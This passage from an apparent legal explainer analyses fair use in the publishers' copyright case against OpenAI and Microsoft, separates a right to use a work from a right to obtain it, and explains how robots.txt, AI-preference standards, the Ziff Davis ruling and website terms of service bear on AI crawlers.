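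Three days earlier, the U.S. Department of Justice had sided with OpenAI in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026). Sag describes such a statement as the government's version of an amicus brief, a brief from someone outside the case, except that the government can file one without the judge's permission. Stein does not have to follow the Department's statement.

On 6 November Stein admitted 56 amicus briefs. Of the 52 that had arrived by 30 October, 26 supported the plaintiffs, 18 the defendants and eight neither (Albanese, 2026, *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). News and publishing associations, Hollywood unions and the filmmaker Ken Burns backed the plaintiffs. Library associations, EFF and technology trade groups backed OpenAI and Microsoft. The parties' last briefs were due on 6 November, with oral argument to follow. By early December 2026 Stein had not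 ruled.

### The argument over purpose

OpenAI says that journalists write articles to engage human readers, whereas it used them "to distill broad patterns of human language and facts about the world". Its lawyers add in *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) that the company wanted a model that could switch between many tasks, so it gathered as broad a range of text as it could. They say this text included some news, but that OpenAI did not seek it out.

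The publishers judge the purpose of the copying by what the finished product does, and argue that people ask a chatbot for the same reason they read a newspaper, to find out what has happened. They quote Microsoft's lead counsel, who described the advantage of chatbots as answering a question instead of returning links to look through. They also rely on *Warhol*, where the Supreme Court said that a copier with a similar purpose needs a justification for taking that particular work. The publishers argue that OpenAI and Microsoft have no such justification, because the companies' own experts admit that the models could have learned to generalise without news. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) summarises the 76-page brief of 23 October in which the publishers made both arguments.

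News was one part of the training data among many, and both sides rely on that fact. OpenAI argues that it shows the company was not building a substitute newspaper, while the publishers argue that OpenAI could have left their articles out. The publishers' argument has become stronger since the Third Circuit held in *Ross* that ease does not excuse copying. But this factor probably favors OpenAI if Stein considers training as a whole, because most uses of ChatGPT have nothing to do with news, and the publishers if he focuses on the part of the product that answers questions about current events.

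The Justice Department told the judge to consider only training, which "does not reveal anything to the public at all". On this view, a claim that a particular output copies an article would need a separate analysis, and OpenAI says the same in a footnote.

### The argument over market harm

Most of the figures OpenAI's lawyers cite concern how often its models copy the publishers' articles. Their expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the articles and found 24 cases of verbatim copying. The publishers' experts found no higher rates, and the longest passages found were 29 and 43 words. When OpenAI's expert asked the models about 710 of the articles, more than 68,000 outputs contained no copying. The publishers' experts then tried to make the models reproduce articles, using over 250 million prompts and some models unavailable to the public. OpenAI says they extracted parts of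 fewer than 2.6 per cent of the articles, and on average under 4.4 per cent of the text of those. In the Google Books case, which Google won, the plaintiffs' researchers had extracted 16 per cent of a book.

That is good evidence that people do not use ChatGPT to read old Times articles for free. It is weak evidence about lost visits, because a reader who gets the gist in different words may not visit either. On visits, OpenAI relies on Avi Goldfarb, an economist it hired. He used data on individual users to test whether people who started using ChatGPT visited the publishers' sites less, and found no effect. OpenAI says the publishers' experts criticised his study but offered no measurement of their own. It also points out that the Times passed its goal of 12 million subscribers in 2025.

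The Times might have grown faster without ChatGPT, so its growth alone is weak evidence that ChatGPT did it no harm. It is also the plaintiff best able to survive losing casual readers. Ziff Davis wrote down its health sites by $54.8 million in August 2026 as their advertising revenue fell, though nobody has shown that chatbots caused the decline.

Much of the publishers' evidence is blacked out, including Microsoft's internal records of how much less often people clicked through to the publishers' sites from its Copilot chatbot than from its Bing search engine. The publishers also say that the defendants must prove the absence of harm. They are right about the rule, but the same rule applied in *Kadrey*, and the plaintiffs there lost for lack of evidence. The Times says its case differs from *Kadrey* and *Bartz* because the plaintiffs in those cases did not show that AI outputs competed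 with their works, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026).

Even if publishers prove that ChatGPT drew readers away, the loss might not count against fair use. OpenAI's main legal argument is that readers who turn to ChatGPT want facts, and a publisher has no right to the income from facts. The Second Circuit, whose decisions bind Stein, said something similar in *Google Books*. If a snippet satisfies a searcher because it contains a historical fact, the lost sale generally concerns an interest that copyright does not protect. *Ross*, which does not bind Stein, points the other way, since Westlaw lost customers to a tool that displayed only public court decisions. Because the Second Circuit said "generally," the publishers could also argue that their case is different, since Google's snippets were useful for finding a book and a chatbot's answer often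 ends the search.

OpenAI also points out that more than 95 per cent of the Times articles in the case appeared before OpenAI existed, and two-thirds before 1981. It is hard to see how training on them could reduce demand for new issues of the paper. The publishers' best answer is Judge Chhabria's theory of market dilution, which does not depend on anyone reading ChatGPT in place of the old articles. They calculate that a million AI-written news articles of 500 words each would cost about $6,800 at OpenAI's published prices, or less than a cent apiece. Their example is Prism News, which they say runs 200 AI-generated publications with four employees.

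These figures show that a flood of cheap articles is possible, but not that it has taken readers from the Times or that training on the Times made the flood worse. The book authors have also lost some of their evidence of displacement. In October Stein struck a study suggesting that AI books were displacing human-written ones, after OpenAI complained that the study's author had not disclosed a conflict of interest over funding. The study's author denies any conflict, but the plaintiffs did not oppose the motion to strike.

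The Justice Department called Chhabria's approach "deeply flawed" because it counts harm from a model's outputs against training and counts competition from works that copy nothing. Its lawyers gave the example of Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Hemingway's stories to see how the sentences worked. By Chhabria's logic, they argued, she would have owed Hemingway something each time she published. They also urged Stein not to defer to the Copyright Office, which had endorsed the dilution theory in 2025.

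The publishers say they have lost licence fees, and note that other AI developers already pay for news. The Justice Department replied that compulsory payment would limit AI training to the few companies rich enough to afford it, and would mostly subsidise old media companies. This policy argument bears only indirectly on whether a licensing market exists.

### Retrieval as a separate use

ChatGPT could not search the web when it launched in November 2022. OpenAI added web search the next year with a feature it calls Browse. OpenAI's lawyers say ChatGPT first gets links and short snippets from Bing, then requests only the pages that look relevant and extracts passages from them. The answer links to its sources.

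OpenAI defends this as a research tool that extracts facts. The user never sees the extracted passages, and the system limits how many words of any one source can appear in the answer. OpenAI says that in over 96 per cent of the instances the publishers complain about, it received only Bing's snippets and never contacted the publisher's site.

OpenAI also claims an implied licence, meaning permission that a court infers from conduct. OpenAI announced its browsing agent in March 2023 and explained how to block it with two lines in robots.txt. Times employees discussed the announcement nine days later, but the newspaper took nearly a year to block the agent. The publishers reply that copyright is not an "opt out" regime, and that their terms of use, their blocking and the lawsuits themselves all amounted to objections. Even if OpenAI is right, the licence would cover only copies it made before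 a publisher blocked it.

The Wikimedia Foundation filed a brief supporting neither party. It agreed with OpenAI that training the models behind ChatGPT was likely fair use, but agreed with the publishers that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely was not, according to Rijo (2026), in *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use*. It also argued that scraping a page should not count as a "use" under copyright law. The publishers disagree, since they want OpenAI held liable for acquiring the articles, whatever it did with them later.

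Wikimedia has its own reasons for distinguishing retrieval from training. Anyone may reuse Wikipedia's text if they credit it and keep it under the same open licence. Those conditions bind only those who need a licence, so if retrieval is fair use, OpenAI can build answers from Wikipedia articles and ignore both. Wikimedia also builds machine-learning tools, and would not want all training to need permission. Bonk (2026), in *The Wikimedia Foundation weighs in on the NYT's case against OpenAI*, reported Wikimedia's warning that an extreme ruling in either direction could threaten the open web.

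### One article, used both ways

Suppose a local newspaper reports at nine in the morning that the city has closed a bridge because inspectors found cracks in two of its supports. A reporter obtained the inspection report, and no other outlet has the story.

Months later, a developer trains a model on the article along with billions of other pages. The model would be almost identical without it. People use the model to write cover letters and fix spreadsheets, and few of them care about the bridge. The developer has copied the whole article, but nobody reads the copy, and the story stopped earning money long ago. To argue market harm, the newspaper has little to rely on except dilution or a lost licence fee.

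At noon on the day of the closure, a commuter asks ChatGPT why the bridge is shut. The system finds the newspaper's article, extracts a passage and writes three sentences with a link. The commuter wanted the same information as the newspaper's readers, on the day the article is worth most, and now has little reason to click. The newspaper's case on purpose and market harm is therefore far stronger against this use than against training.

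The newspaper may still lose. If the three sentences give only the facts in new words, OpenAI's argument from Google Books applies in full, because the newspaper's copyright does not cover the facts about the cracks. The newspaper would have to persuade the court that copying its page to serve its own readers is unfair even when the answer copies none of its wording. A court accepted similar reasoning against Ross. If ChatGPT had instead repeated two of the newspaper's paragraphs, the newspaper could sue over the answer itself, wherever the model had got the words.

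The distinction also works less well for text that keeps its value, such as a guide to descaling a coffee machine. The model may have learned the steps in training, from this guide and hundreds like it, and can answer without fetching anything. The site then loses a visit because of training. Encyclopaedia articles are more like the coffee-machine guide than the bridge story, so Wikimedia's distinction may protect newspapers better than it protects Wikipedia.

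### What a ruling would decide

If Stein rules that training was fair use, the publishers' training claims fail unless they win on appeal. Their section 1202 claim, that OpenAI's software dropped bylines and copyright notices from the articles, would probably fail too. OpenAI argues that removing such information for a fair use cannot help anyone infringe. The ruling would not settle the claims over retrieval and outputs. Those may be decided piecemeal, because the publishers have asked for judgment on them only against Microsoft while a request for sanctions against OpenAI is pending.

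A ruling that training is fair use would not require the Times to send its next article to OpenAI's crawler. The Justice Department acknowledged in a footnote that publishers can sell developers access to real-time and paywalled content whether or not training is fair use, and that some already do.

If the publishers win, the court must still set damages. The publishers want statutory damages, which the Copyright Act sets within a range for each work, and they want each article, rather than each newspaper issue, to count as a work. At the ordinary minimum of $750 per work, damages for a million articles would be $750 million. A jury would also have to deal with the articles that fall below the matching thresholds. Other developers could argue that their products or evidence differ, and would remain free to report the same facts as the Times.

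Stein could also find that the facts are too disputed for either side to win without a trial. Judge Bibas found the same in *Ross* in 2023, but later changed his mind.

Any appeal would go to the Second Circuit, which covers New York. The losing side would normally have to wait for a final judgment, but the judges could allow an early appeal, as they did in *Ross*. If the Second Circuit disagreed with the Third about training, the Supreme Court would have a stronger reason to take up the question.

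## Why permission to use a work is not a right to obtain it

The New York Times could go on refusing OpenAI's crawler even if the Supreme Court held that training on news articles is fair use. The argument for this has four steps:

1. Fair use means that a copy does not infringe. Under section 107, a fair use "is not an infringement of copyright".
2. Fair use is therefore a liberty of the user, and a liberty puts no duty on anyone else to help.
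3. So a publisher may withhold its pages even if training on them is fair.
4. Whether the law also punishes a developer who gets the pages anyway depends on other rules, including contract law, computer-access law and section 1201.

The first step restates the statute. The third step holds only if no other law requires the publisher to supply its pages, which is normally true of private websites in the United States. Most of the disagreement is about the second step and about whether the law should leave users with only a liberty.

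### Liberties and claims

People use the word "right" for two things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* gives an example of each. You have a right to pick up a shell you find on the beach, which means only that you have no duty to leave it there. An employee has a right to her wages, which means that her employer has a duty to pay them. The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1919), in *Hohfeld on Rights*, called the first a privilege and the second a claim. Later writers often call them a liberty and a claim-right. Only a claim-right always comes with somebody else's duty, so a faster beachcomber who gets to the shell first has done you no wrong.

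Hohfeld illustrated the distinction with a salad whose owners tell a man, "Eat the salad, if you can", but do not promise to stay out of his way. The man wrongs nobody if he manages to eat it, and an owner who holds on to the dish so tightly that he can't eat it does not wrong him either.

Devlin Hartline (2013), writing on the blog Copyhype, applied this to copyright. The copyright owner has a claim because everyone else has a duty not to copy the work. Fair use removes that duty for a particular copy, so the owner can't sue over it, but it doesn't give anyone a duty to make the copying possible. Hartline concluded that the owner, or anyone else, may make fair use as difficult as they like, or even impossible. That goes slightly too far, since other laws limit how they may do it. For example, a publisher can block a crawler but can't break into the developer's servers to erase a copy.

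Many people insist that fair use is a right, and the headline of Techdirt's *Reminder* says that it is not an exception or a defence. A commenter on the article replied that he had plenty of books on his shelf and no duty to hand them over to someone who wanted to make fair use of them. The two positions are compatible because in ordinary speech a liberty is a kind of right, and the liberty to use a work does not oblige anyone else to supply it.

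A more serious complaint is that a liberty nobody can exercise is worth little. Lord Lindley, an English judge, made a version of this point when he wrote that a person's liberty to deal with others is "nugatory" unless those others are free to deal with him. In the same passage, he treated everyone else as having a general duty not to interfere with that liberty. Hohfeld replied that the duty does not follow from the liberty. The law may impose such a duty, but whether it should is "ultimately a question of justice and policy".

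University libraries have a practical case for adding a right to obtain works. *AI Is Reigniting Decades-Old Questions Over Digital Rights, but Fair Use Prevails* (Klosek and Teremi, 2025) describes a publisher that banned AI uses of some material the University of California, Berkeley had licensed. The publisher told the library that AI rights would cost significantly more, but then could not provide a price or terms. A researcher there might have an excellent fair-use defence but no practical way to rely on it.

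Klosek and Teremi point to a 2002 bill by Representative Zoe Lofgren as a model. It would have voided terms restricting fair use in non-negotiable licences for publicly distributed works, but it would not have required publishers to distribute anything. A claim to access would have to go further, perhaps along the lines Efroni explores in *Towards a Doctrine of “Fair Access” in Copyright*.

The value of fair use to a developer depends on how many sources offer the work. A wire-service story may appear on a hundred sites, so one site's refusal barely hinders a developer. If a single company holds the only digital copy of an old trade journal, its refusal can make fair use of that journal nearly worthless.

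### What the courts have said about access

The usual authority for the second step is *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a 2001 Second Circuit decision that binds Judge Stein. Eric Corley's magazine had posted a DVD decryption program online, and film studios sued under section 1201. The defendants argued that applying the statute this way eliminated fair use. The court called this an "extravagant claim" and wrote that no court had ever held fair use to be "a guarantee of access to copyrighted material" so that people could copy it by their preferred method or in its original format.

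The court gave the example of a film critic, who may quote a film's dialogue but has no constitutional right to bring a film camera into the cinema to improve the review. Similarly, someone who wants a clip from a DVD can point a camcorder at the screen, so the statute has not prevented fair use, even though the copy will be worse.

People sometimes cite *Corley* for more than it decided. The defendants did not claim to be making fair use of any film themselves, and they had little evidence that the law hampered others' fair use. In the court's examples, the user also still had some other way to copy. The Second Circuit did not have to consider a restriction as broad as a publisher closing off every way to obtain a text.

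A security researcher and an inventor who wanted to get past digital locks challenged section 1201 as a violation of free speech. They argued that the fair-use defence was no help if the statute kept them from reaching the works. In *Green v. United States Department of Justice*, Pillard (2024) wrote for the federal appeals court in Washington that the First Amendment does not guarantee fair users "unfettered or privileged access" to the works they want to use. If it did, she wrote, a theatre critic who wanted a photograph for a review could ignore the theatre's ban on photography. People routinely need the copyright owner's consent to see a work at all, and they usually get it by paying.

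In *Green*, the court rejected an attempt to strike down the statute as a whole. Someone making fair use of a work they could not otherwise reach could still argue that the law is unconstitutional in that situation, but the court gave such arguments little encouragement.

Copyright also does not require authors to give the public access to their work in exchange for exclusive rights. Patents do involve roughly that exchange, since an inventor must disclose the invention to get one. In *Eldred v. Ashcroft* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court majority contrasted the two, writing that for copyright, disclosure is "the desired objective, not something exacted from the author". A novelist who keeps a manuscript in a drawer still holds the copyright and has no duty to show anyone the manuscript.

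### The free-speech objection

*Eldred* also provides the best support for the opposing argument. Copyright restricts what people may say, but the Supreme Court has explained that it is compatible with the First Amendment because it leaves facts and ideas free and allows fair use. The majority in *Eldred* called these "built-in First Amendment accommodations" when it upheld a law that extended copyright by twenty years. The Court relied on them again in *Golan v. Holder* (2012), when it upheld a law that restored copyright in foreign works that Americans had been using freely.

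If fair use is part of what makes copyright constitutional, private barriers that keep fair users out seem to remove that safeguard while leaving copyright's restrictions in place. In *Green*, EFF, whose lawyers helped represent the plaintiffs, argued that section 1201 chills free expression and impedes scientific research. Authors Alliance fears that website owners could decide whether anyone gets to use facts or make fair use. Its example is YouTube, whose terms require anyone remixing a video to get YouTube's permission even when the video's creator has agreed.

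Legally, the First Amendment restrains the government, not private owners. In *Hohfeld's First Amendment*, Schauer (2008) uses Hohfeld's terms to explain that American free-speech law gives speakers a liberty to speak with their own resources, but no claim to a platform, an audience or anyone else's property. For example, a private university may discipline students for speech that a state university would have to tolerate. The closest thing to an exception is that governments must let people speak in streets and parks.

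Publishers also have speech rights. The majority in *Eldred* wrote that the First Amendment protects the freedom to decline to speak, so a law that required a newspaper to send its articles to every developer who asked could raise a free-speech problem.

This reply works well for the third step of the argument, where a publisher refuses to send a page, but less well for the fourth, where a court awards damages against a developer for getting past a barrier. The court's award is government action, so the First Amendment applies. In *Green*, the court therefore tested section 1201 under intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important public interest unrelated to suppressing speech without burdening much more speech than necessary. It found that the statute passed in each situation the plaintiffs had put forward, but another access rule might fail. Authors Alliance's worry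 that courts might turn a site's robots.txt instructions into law is also about the fourth step.

Schauer's account of constitutional rights weakens the reply as a matter of principle. He says that rights throughout the American Constitution bind only the government and only require it to leave people alone, a rule that has little to do with free speech in particular. Courts in South Africa and India do enforce claims to government help. So the view that freedom of speech should include access to knowledge is logically coherent, though it would require a different law from the one American courts apply.

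### Use and access combined

Because the two questions are separate, there are four possible situations.

| | Publisher gives access | Publisher refuses access |
|---|---|---|
| Training is fair use | The developer may copy and train without a copyright licence, subject to any valid conditions on access | The developer may train on a lawful copy from elsewhere, but cannot make the publisher send one |
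| Training is not fair use | People at the developer may read the page, but training needs the copyright owner's permission | The developer needs the copyright owner's permission and a source for the text |

If training is fair use and the pages are openly accessible, the copyright owner can't charge for training. The publisher can still set conditions on access, such as a limit on how fast a crawler may fetch pages. Whether a court would enforce a condition that forbids training depends partly on preemption, the rule that federal copyright law overrides some state-law claims.

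If training is fair use but the publisher refuses access, a developer owes nothing for the training but might still pay for speed, clean formatting or articles that no other site carries. If it bypasses the publisher's access controls instead, its fair-use defence may not help. Pillard gives the example of a filmmaker who uses real news footage of the September 11 attacks in a drama. Even if that use is fair, the filmmaker can be liable under section 1201 for breaking a digital lock to get the footage, unless a statutory exemption applies.

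Copyright law can be one of the "other rules" in the fourth step, because obtaining a work online usually means copying it. In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup found that training on books was fair use but ruled against Anthropic over the pirated copies in its library.

When training is not fair use, having access to a page does not help the developer much. Ross lost even though the writers who worked for it could see Westlaw's headnotes. Similarly, if a freelancer kept the copyright in a newspaper article, open access to the newspaper's site does not give a developer the freelancer's permission to train on it.

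If training is not fair use and the newspaper also refuses access, the developer may have to deal with both the freelancer and the newspaper. The freelancer can license the article for training but cannot require the newspaper to provide the page. In practice, the freelancer would probably email the developer a copy.

### Old texts and bare facts

Public-domain text is a good test of the argument, because a developer who copies it does not need fair use. Hohfeld's 1913 article on rights is out of copyright, and the University of Texas had a copy on its server. Hartline pointed out that the university could password-protect the file and admit everyone except one person. That person could freely copy the article from any other source, but would have no claim against the university.

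The statement in *Golan* that "Anyone has free access to the public domain" is about copyright, though it may seem to imply a right to obtain works. Musicians in the United States had been able to perform Prokofiev's *Peter and the Wolf* without a licence until Congress restored its copyright, and they argued that this freedom was permanently theirs. The Court rejected that argument, and it never suggested that anyone had been obliged to give them the score.

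A publisher still has weak control over public-domain text. Section 1201 protects only works under copyright, so it does not cover a paywall around public-domain text. Once a reader has the text, copyright does not stop them from passing it on. The publisher must rely on its contract with the reader and on the paywall itself.

Facts are similar. In *Eldred*, the majority wrote that every fact in a work becomes "instantly available for public exploitation at the moment of publication". But the newspaper that discovered the cracks in the bridge can still put its story behind a paywall. Until someone repeats the news, only subscribers can get it, even though anyone may use it. A subscriber can tell the neighbours, a rival paper can report the cracks in its own words, and a developer can train on the rival's report if the law permits it.

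To take the facts from the original story, a developer's software normally has to copy the whole article, including its wording. That copy needs a licence or a fair-use defence, even though using the facts does not.

### Earlier copies and implied consent

Suppose a newspaper leaves its site open in March and blocks OpenAI's crawler in April. In June, OpenAI trains a model on pages it fetched in March. If training is fair use, the block does not make the June training an infringement, because fair use does not depend on the newspaper's permission. The block does keep OpenAI from getting the April articles. The newspaper might also have a contract claim if its terms in March already forbade training.

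This liberty is not necessarily permanent. The musicians in *Golan* lost such a liberty when Congress changed the law. Congress gave some protection to people who had already been exploiting the restored works, but the Constitution did not require it to.

Developers also say that a publisher who puts pages on the open web has consented to crawlers. OpenAI makes a version of this argument about ChatGPT's browsing. The argument has some merit, because a neighbour's invitation removes your duty to stay off the property, and a public web page looks a lot like an invitation to request it.

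An invitation to reuse a work does not cover every way of obtaining it. In an April 2025 survey of 66 open-access repositories, which store research papers for anyone to read, more than 90 per cent reported AI bots scraping their sites. About two-thirds of those had suffered disruptions to their service. Kathleen Shearer, who runs the confederation that did the survey, said that "in a sense, we welcome the reuse of the contents", but that is hard to read as consent to an outage. Copyhype, which reported the figures in 2026, adds that publishing openly does not give up copyright. Creative Commons licences, which let people reuse a work on conditions such as giving credit, depend on the author keeping copyright.

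If a court did find implied consent, the developer would have a defence for the pages it fetched while the invitation stood. It would not have a claim to any more pages, because permission is only a liberty and does not oblige the site's owner to keep providing access.

Pillard notes that courts once explained fair use as an author's implied consent to reasonable uses of the work. Taken literally, that theory would let any publisher prevent fair use of its pages by posting a notice. Section 107 makes no exception for such notices, and a critic may quote a book even if its author objects.

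### Copies from someone else

A developer can also buy a dataset from a company that scraped the newspaper earlier. The developer never visited the newspaper's site, so it has probably not agreed to the site's terms or bypassed any barrier. If training is fair use, the newspaper's refusal to deal with the developer does very little to prevent it from training on the articles.

Selling copies is a separate use from training on them, so the seller needs a licence or fair-use argument that covers the sale. A dataset can also come with terms, as the Times articles that OpenAI got from the Linguistic Data Consortium did.

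Getting a copy from someone else does not make the use fair, either. In 1979 a writer at The Nation got hold of proofs of Gerald Ford's memoirs, and the magazine printed about 300 words of excerpts before the book came out. Time cancelled its deal to publish the first excerpt. The publisher sued, and the Supreme Court applied the ordinary fair-use test and ruled against The Nation, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Harper and Row v. Nation Enterprises* recounts. The Nation also could not have made the publisher hand over the proofs.

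### If training is not fair use

The separation also limits what publishers would gain from winning. A ruling against training would let copyright owners demand payment or sue over copies of their own wording, but it would not give them control over facts. The majority in *Eldred* wrote that copyright gives its holder "no monopoly on any knowledge". If the rival paper licensed its report on the bridge, the developer could train on it without paying the newspaper that broke the story.

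The ruling would not automatically cover other kinds of copying, because courts judge each use separately. A scientist who uses software to search large collections of papers for patterns could still win after a chatbot developer had lost. But EFF warns that requiring permission for AI training could threaten this kind of research, known as text and data mining. The worry is reasonable, because a judge who rejected training in broad terms would give copyright owners an argument against the scientist too.

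Publishers would also not gain rights over works they do not own. A website that hosts Jane Austen's novels could not sue anyone for training on them. A platform whose users own their posts would normally have no copyright claim over those posts, but it could still block crawlers.

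## Instructions and contracts: robots.txt and terms of service

A platform that does not own its users' posts can still tell crawlers not to collect them. It can put the instruction in robots.txt, a file for crawler software to read, or in its terms of service. Neither stops a request from reaching the server. No American court has yet held that ignoring robots.txt is illegal in itself. Terms of service can bind a crawler's operator, but only if the operator agreed to them and copyright law does not override the agreement.

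### How a crawler reads robots.txt

Martijn Koster, a software engineer, devised robots.txt in 1994. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, later turned it into a formal one, written by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, in *RFC 9309*. Suppose a newspaper posts this file:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /members/
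Allow: /members/about.html
```

A crawler that follows the standard fetches robots.txt before anything else and looks for a group of rules under its own name. If it finds none, it uses the group marked with an asterisk. It then compares the page's address with each rule in the group and follows the longest one that matches. If no rule matches, it may fetch the page.

| Crawler | Page requested | Rule that decides | Result |
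|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | /news/bridge.html | Disallow: / | Do not fetch |
| GPTBot | /members/about.html | Disallow: / | Do not fetch |
| Any unnamed crawler | /news/bridge.html | None matches | Fetch |
| Any unnamed crawler | /members/list.html | Disallow: /members/ | Do not fetch |
| Any unnamed crawler | /members/about.html | Allow: /members/about.html | Fetch |

A crawler with its own group ignores the general one, so a publisher can allow access by mistake. If the newspaper changed GPTBot's rule to disallow only the sports pages, GPTBot could fetch the members' pages that unnamed crawlers have to skip.

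Under the standard, a crawler may fetch anything on the site if the server replies that robots.txt does not exist. If the server is broken, the crawler must assume that everything is off limits, though after about 30 days it may treat the file as missing. Crawlers may generally reuse a saved copy of the file for up to 24 hours, so if a newspaper adds a rule on Monday morning, crawlers may still follow the old rules until Tuesday morning.

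"Must" here describes what a crawler has to do to comply with the standard, which is voluntary. Koster and colleagues write that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". They advise anyone who wants to control access to use a real security measure such as a password, and warn that listing a private page in robots.txt makes its location public.

Robots.txt rules can refer only to crawlers' names and page addresses. A newspaper can therefore allow crawling for search and refuse it for training only if the crawler's operator uses a separate name for each purpose, as OpenAI does. The newspaper can't use the standard rules to set a price, ask for credit or require a developer to delete an article later. If an article is copied to another site, that site's robots.txt file applies to the copy. Operators also supply their crawlers' names and can fake them.

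### Newer signals about AI use

Two projects aim to let publishers give more detailed instructions. In January 2025 the IETF set up a working group called AI Preferences, or AIPREF, to agree on a standard way of stating how AI developers may use a page. It planned one document to define the categories of use and another to explain how to attach a preference to content. In earlier drafts, a site could add a line such as `Content-Usage: train-ai=n` to robots.txt, and the preference would apply to every crawler, whatever its name.

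The group expected to finish by September 2025, when it asked for final comments. The IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) reports that the response was not what the group had expected. Notes from a 2026 meeting of the IETF AIPREF Working Group record that the call for comments had failed to produce consensus and that the chairs wanted to cut back the contentious terms. The IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page shows that the document on attaching preferences had expired by July 2026, though the page still gave August as the target for both that document and the vocabulary. The August draft of the vocabulary, Keller and Thomson's *AI Preference Vocabulary* (2026), warns in capitals that its contents do not reflect consensus.

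Publishers and technology companies moved faster with Really Simple Licensing (RSL), which lets site owners link from robots.txt to a machine-readable licence. They can use the licence to allow search and forbid training, or to ask for payment or credit. The RSL Technical Steering Committee (2025) published version 1.0 on 10 December 2025 and claimed more than 1,500 endorsers. The new endorsers it named included the Associated Press, The Guardian and Stack Overflow, but no major AI developer.

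A publisher that wants to keep its articles out of AI summaries in search results may have to give up its place in ordinary search as well, as the RSL Collective told the British Parliament in its *Written evidence (AIC0023)*. RSL addresses this problem by letting the publisher state that it allows search indexing but not AI summaries, though it cannot make a search company comply.

Neither AIPREF nor RSL makes robots.txt a stronger legal instrument. AIPREF's charter excludes enforcement. Under the robots.txt standard, crawlers "may" interpret additional lines, so a crawler can ignore an RSL licence and still fully comply. A clearer statement could still help a publisher, because a developer would find it harder to claim it had misunderstood what the publisher wanted. In the European Union, a machine-readable refusal can also have legal force under a statute.

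### Ziff Davis v. OpenAI

Ziff Davis tried to enforce robots.txt through section 1201, which bans circumventing access controls. It alleged that OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, copied its pages despite instructions in its robots.txt files to stay away. The ban covers only a measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work, and Ziff Davis argued that robots.txt was such a measure.

Judge Stein dismissed the claim on 15 December 2025. Under the statute, a measure controls access if a person normally has to apply some information, process or treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work. Robots.txt, unlike a password, does not meet that definition, because a crawler can ignore the file and still get the page. Stein compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign, which does not control access to a lawn. He also held that disregarding an instruction is not circumvention,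 so the claim would have failed even if robots.txt were an access control.

Ziff Davis asked to amend its complaint with stronger allegations, which the Canadian lawyer Sookman reproduces. It alleged that reputable companies build their crawlers to obey robots.txt and that OpenAI had encouraged sites to rely on the file. It also alleged that OpenAI employees then found that obeying robots.txt hindered their work, and that the company reconfigured GPTBot to bypass it.

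Stein refused three days after the first ruling. He reasoned that even under the new allegations, the file has an effect only if the crawler's maker chooses to build a crawler that reads it. This reading of section 1201 is hard to fault, and it matches what Koster and colleagues wrote in the standard. But the new allegations are that the company invited publishers to rely on a signal and then ignored it. If they are true, the better complaint may be about the broken assurance, which section 1201 does not address.

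The ruling leaves most of the law on robots.txt unsettled. For *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, the law professor Eric Goldman searched a database of American court decisions and found only 17 that mentioned robots.txt or robot exclusion. He points out that Stein interpreted the wording of one statute, so other claims, such as trespass, remain open. He also expects scrapers to cite the "keep off the grass" passage to argue that the file has no legal effect.

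Like a "keep off the grass" sign, a robots.txt file doesn't physically stop anyone, but it can tell visitors that the owner objects. In *Field v. Google* (2006), a federal judge in Nevada held that an author had given Google an implied licence to show saved copies of his pages, because he knew he could add a tag to prevent this and chose not to. By the same reasoning, a newspaper that disallows GPTBot in robots.txt makes it much harder for OpenAI to claim the newspaper's consent.

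### Clicking, reading and agreeing

A contract can forbid things that section 1201 does not, but it binds only people who agree to it. Websites commonly seek agreement in two ways. Some sites show visitors the terms and make them click "I agree" before they can open an account. Courts usually enforce these "clickwrap" agreements, even if the visitor read nothing. Other sites link to their terms at the bottom of the page and declare that anyone who uses the site accepts them. Courts are more sceptical of this approach, known as "browsewrap".

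Terms of service bind a visitor only if the visitor knew or should have known about them and then did something that showed agreement. In the leading case, *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), the Second Circuit refused to hold people to terms they could have found only by scrolling past a download button.

A company that runs a crawler can agree to a website's terms, even though the crawler itself cannot. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), Verio used software to query a database of domain-name owners every day so that it could sell them services. Each reply came with terms forbidding this kind of marketing. Verio argued that it wasn't bound because it saw the terms only after receiving the data. The Second Circuit compared Verio to someone who takes an apple from a roadside stand and notices the price only after biting into it. That excuse might work on the first day, but not for someone who comes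 back daily and already knows the price.

A newspaper could apply the same reasoning to a developer by sending the developer's lawyers a copy of its terms. The developer would then know the terms when it visited again, but those visits might not show that it agreed to them. The customer at the stand needs permission to take the apple because it belongs to the stand's owner. A developer may believe that it needs nobody's permission to request a public page. If so, requesting another one does not clearly mean that it has accepted an offer.

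*Meta v. Bright Data* (2024) shows that a platform can lose even against a company that agreed to its terms of service. Bright Data, an Israeli firm that scrapes websites and sells the results, had Facebook and Instagram accounts and had accepted their terms, which banned automated collection without permission. Meta sued it over scraping, which Bright Data said it had done only while logged out, from pages that anyone could see.

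Judge Edward Chen granted Bright Data summary judgment on Meta's contract claim in January 2024. He read the terms as governing what people did as users of Facebook and Instagram, which did not include viewing or scraping public pages while logged out. Meta had no evidence that Bright Data had scraped while logged in. The next month, Meta dropped its remaining claim and gave up its right to appeal.

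Chen was interpreting the wording of Meta's terms, so the decision does not rule out contractual limits on logged-out scraping, though it is often read that way. Meta has since reworded Facebook's terms to forbid automated collection whether or not the collector is logged in. The new terms may bind a scraper with an account, but if a scraper never opened one and so never clicked to accept them, Meta would have to prove that it had notice of the terms and agreed to them, as in *Register.com*.

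Penguin Random House now states in its books that nobody may use them to train AI systems, and the publisher Elsevier has a similar notice on its website. Klosek and Teremi compare these notices with the baseball broadcasts that forbid any "account of this game" without the league's consent. A fan who describes the game to a friend breaks no promise, because he never agreed to the terms. Similarly, a notice in a book creates no contract with a developer who buys it, unless the developer accepted the notice as a condition of the sale.

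### When copyright law overrides a contract

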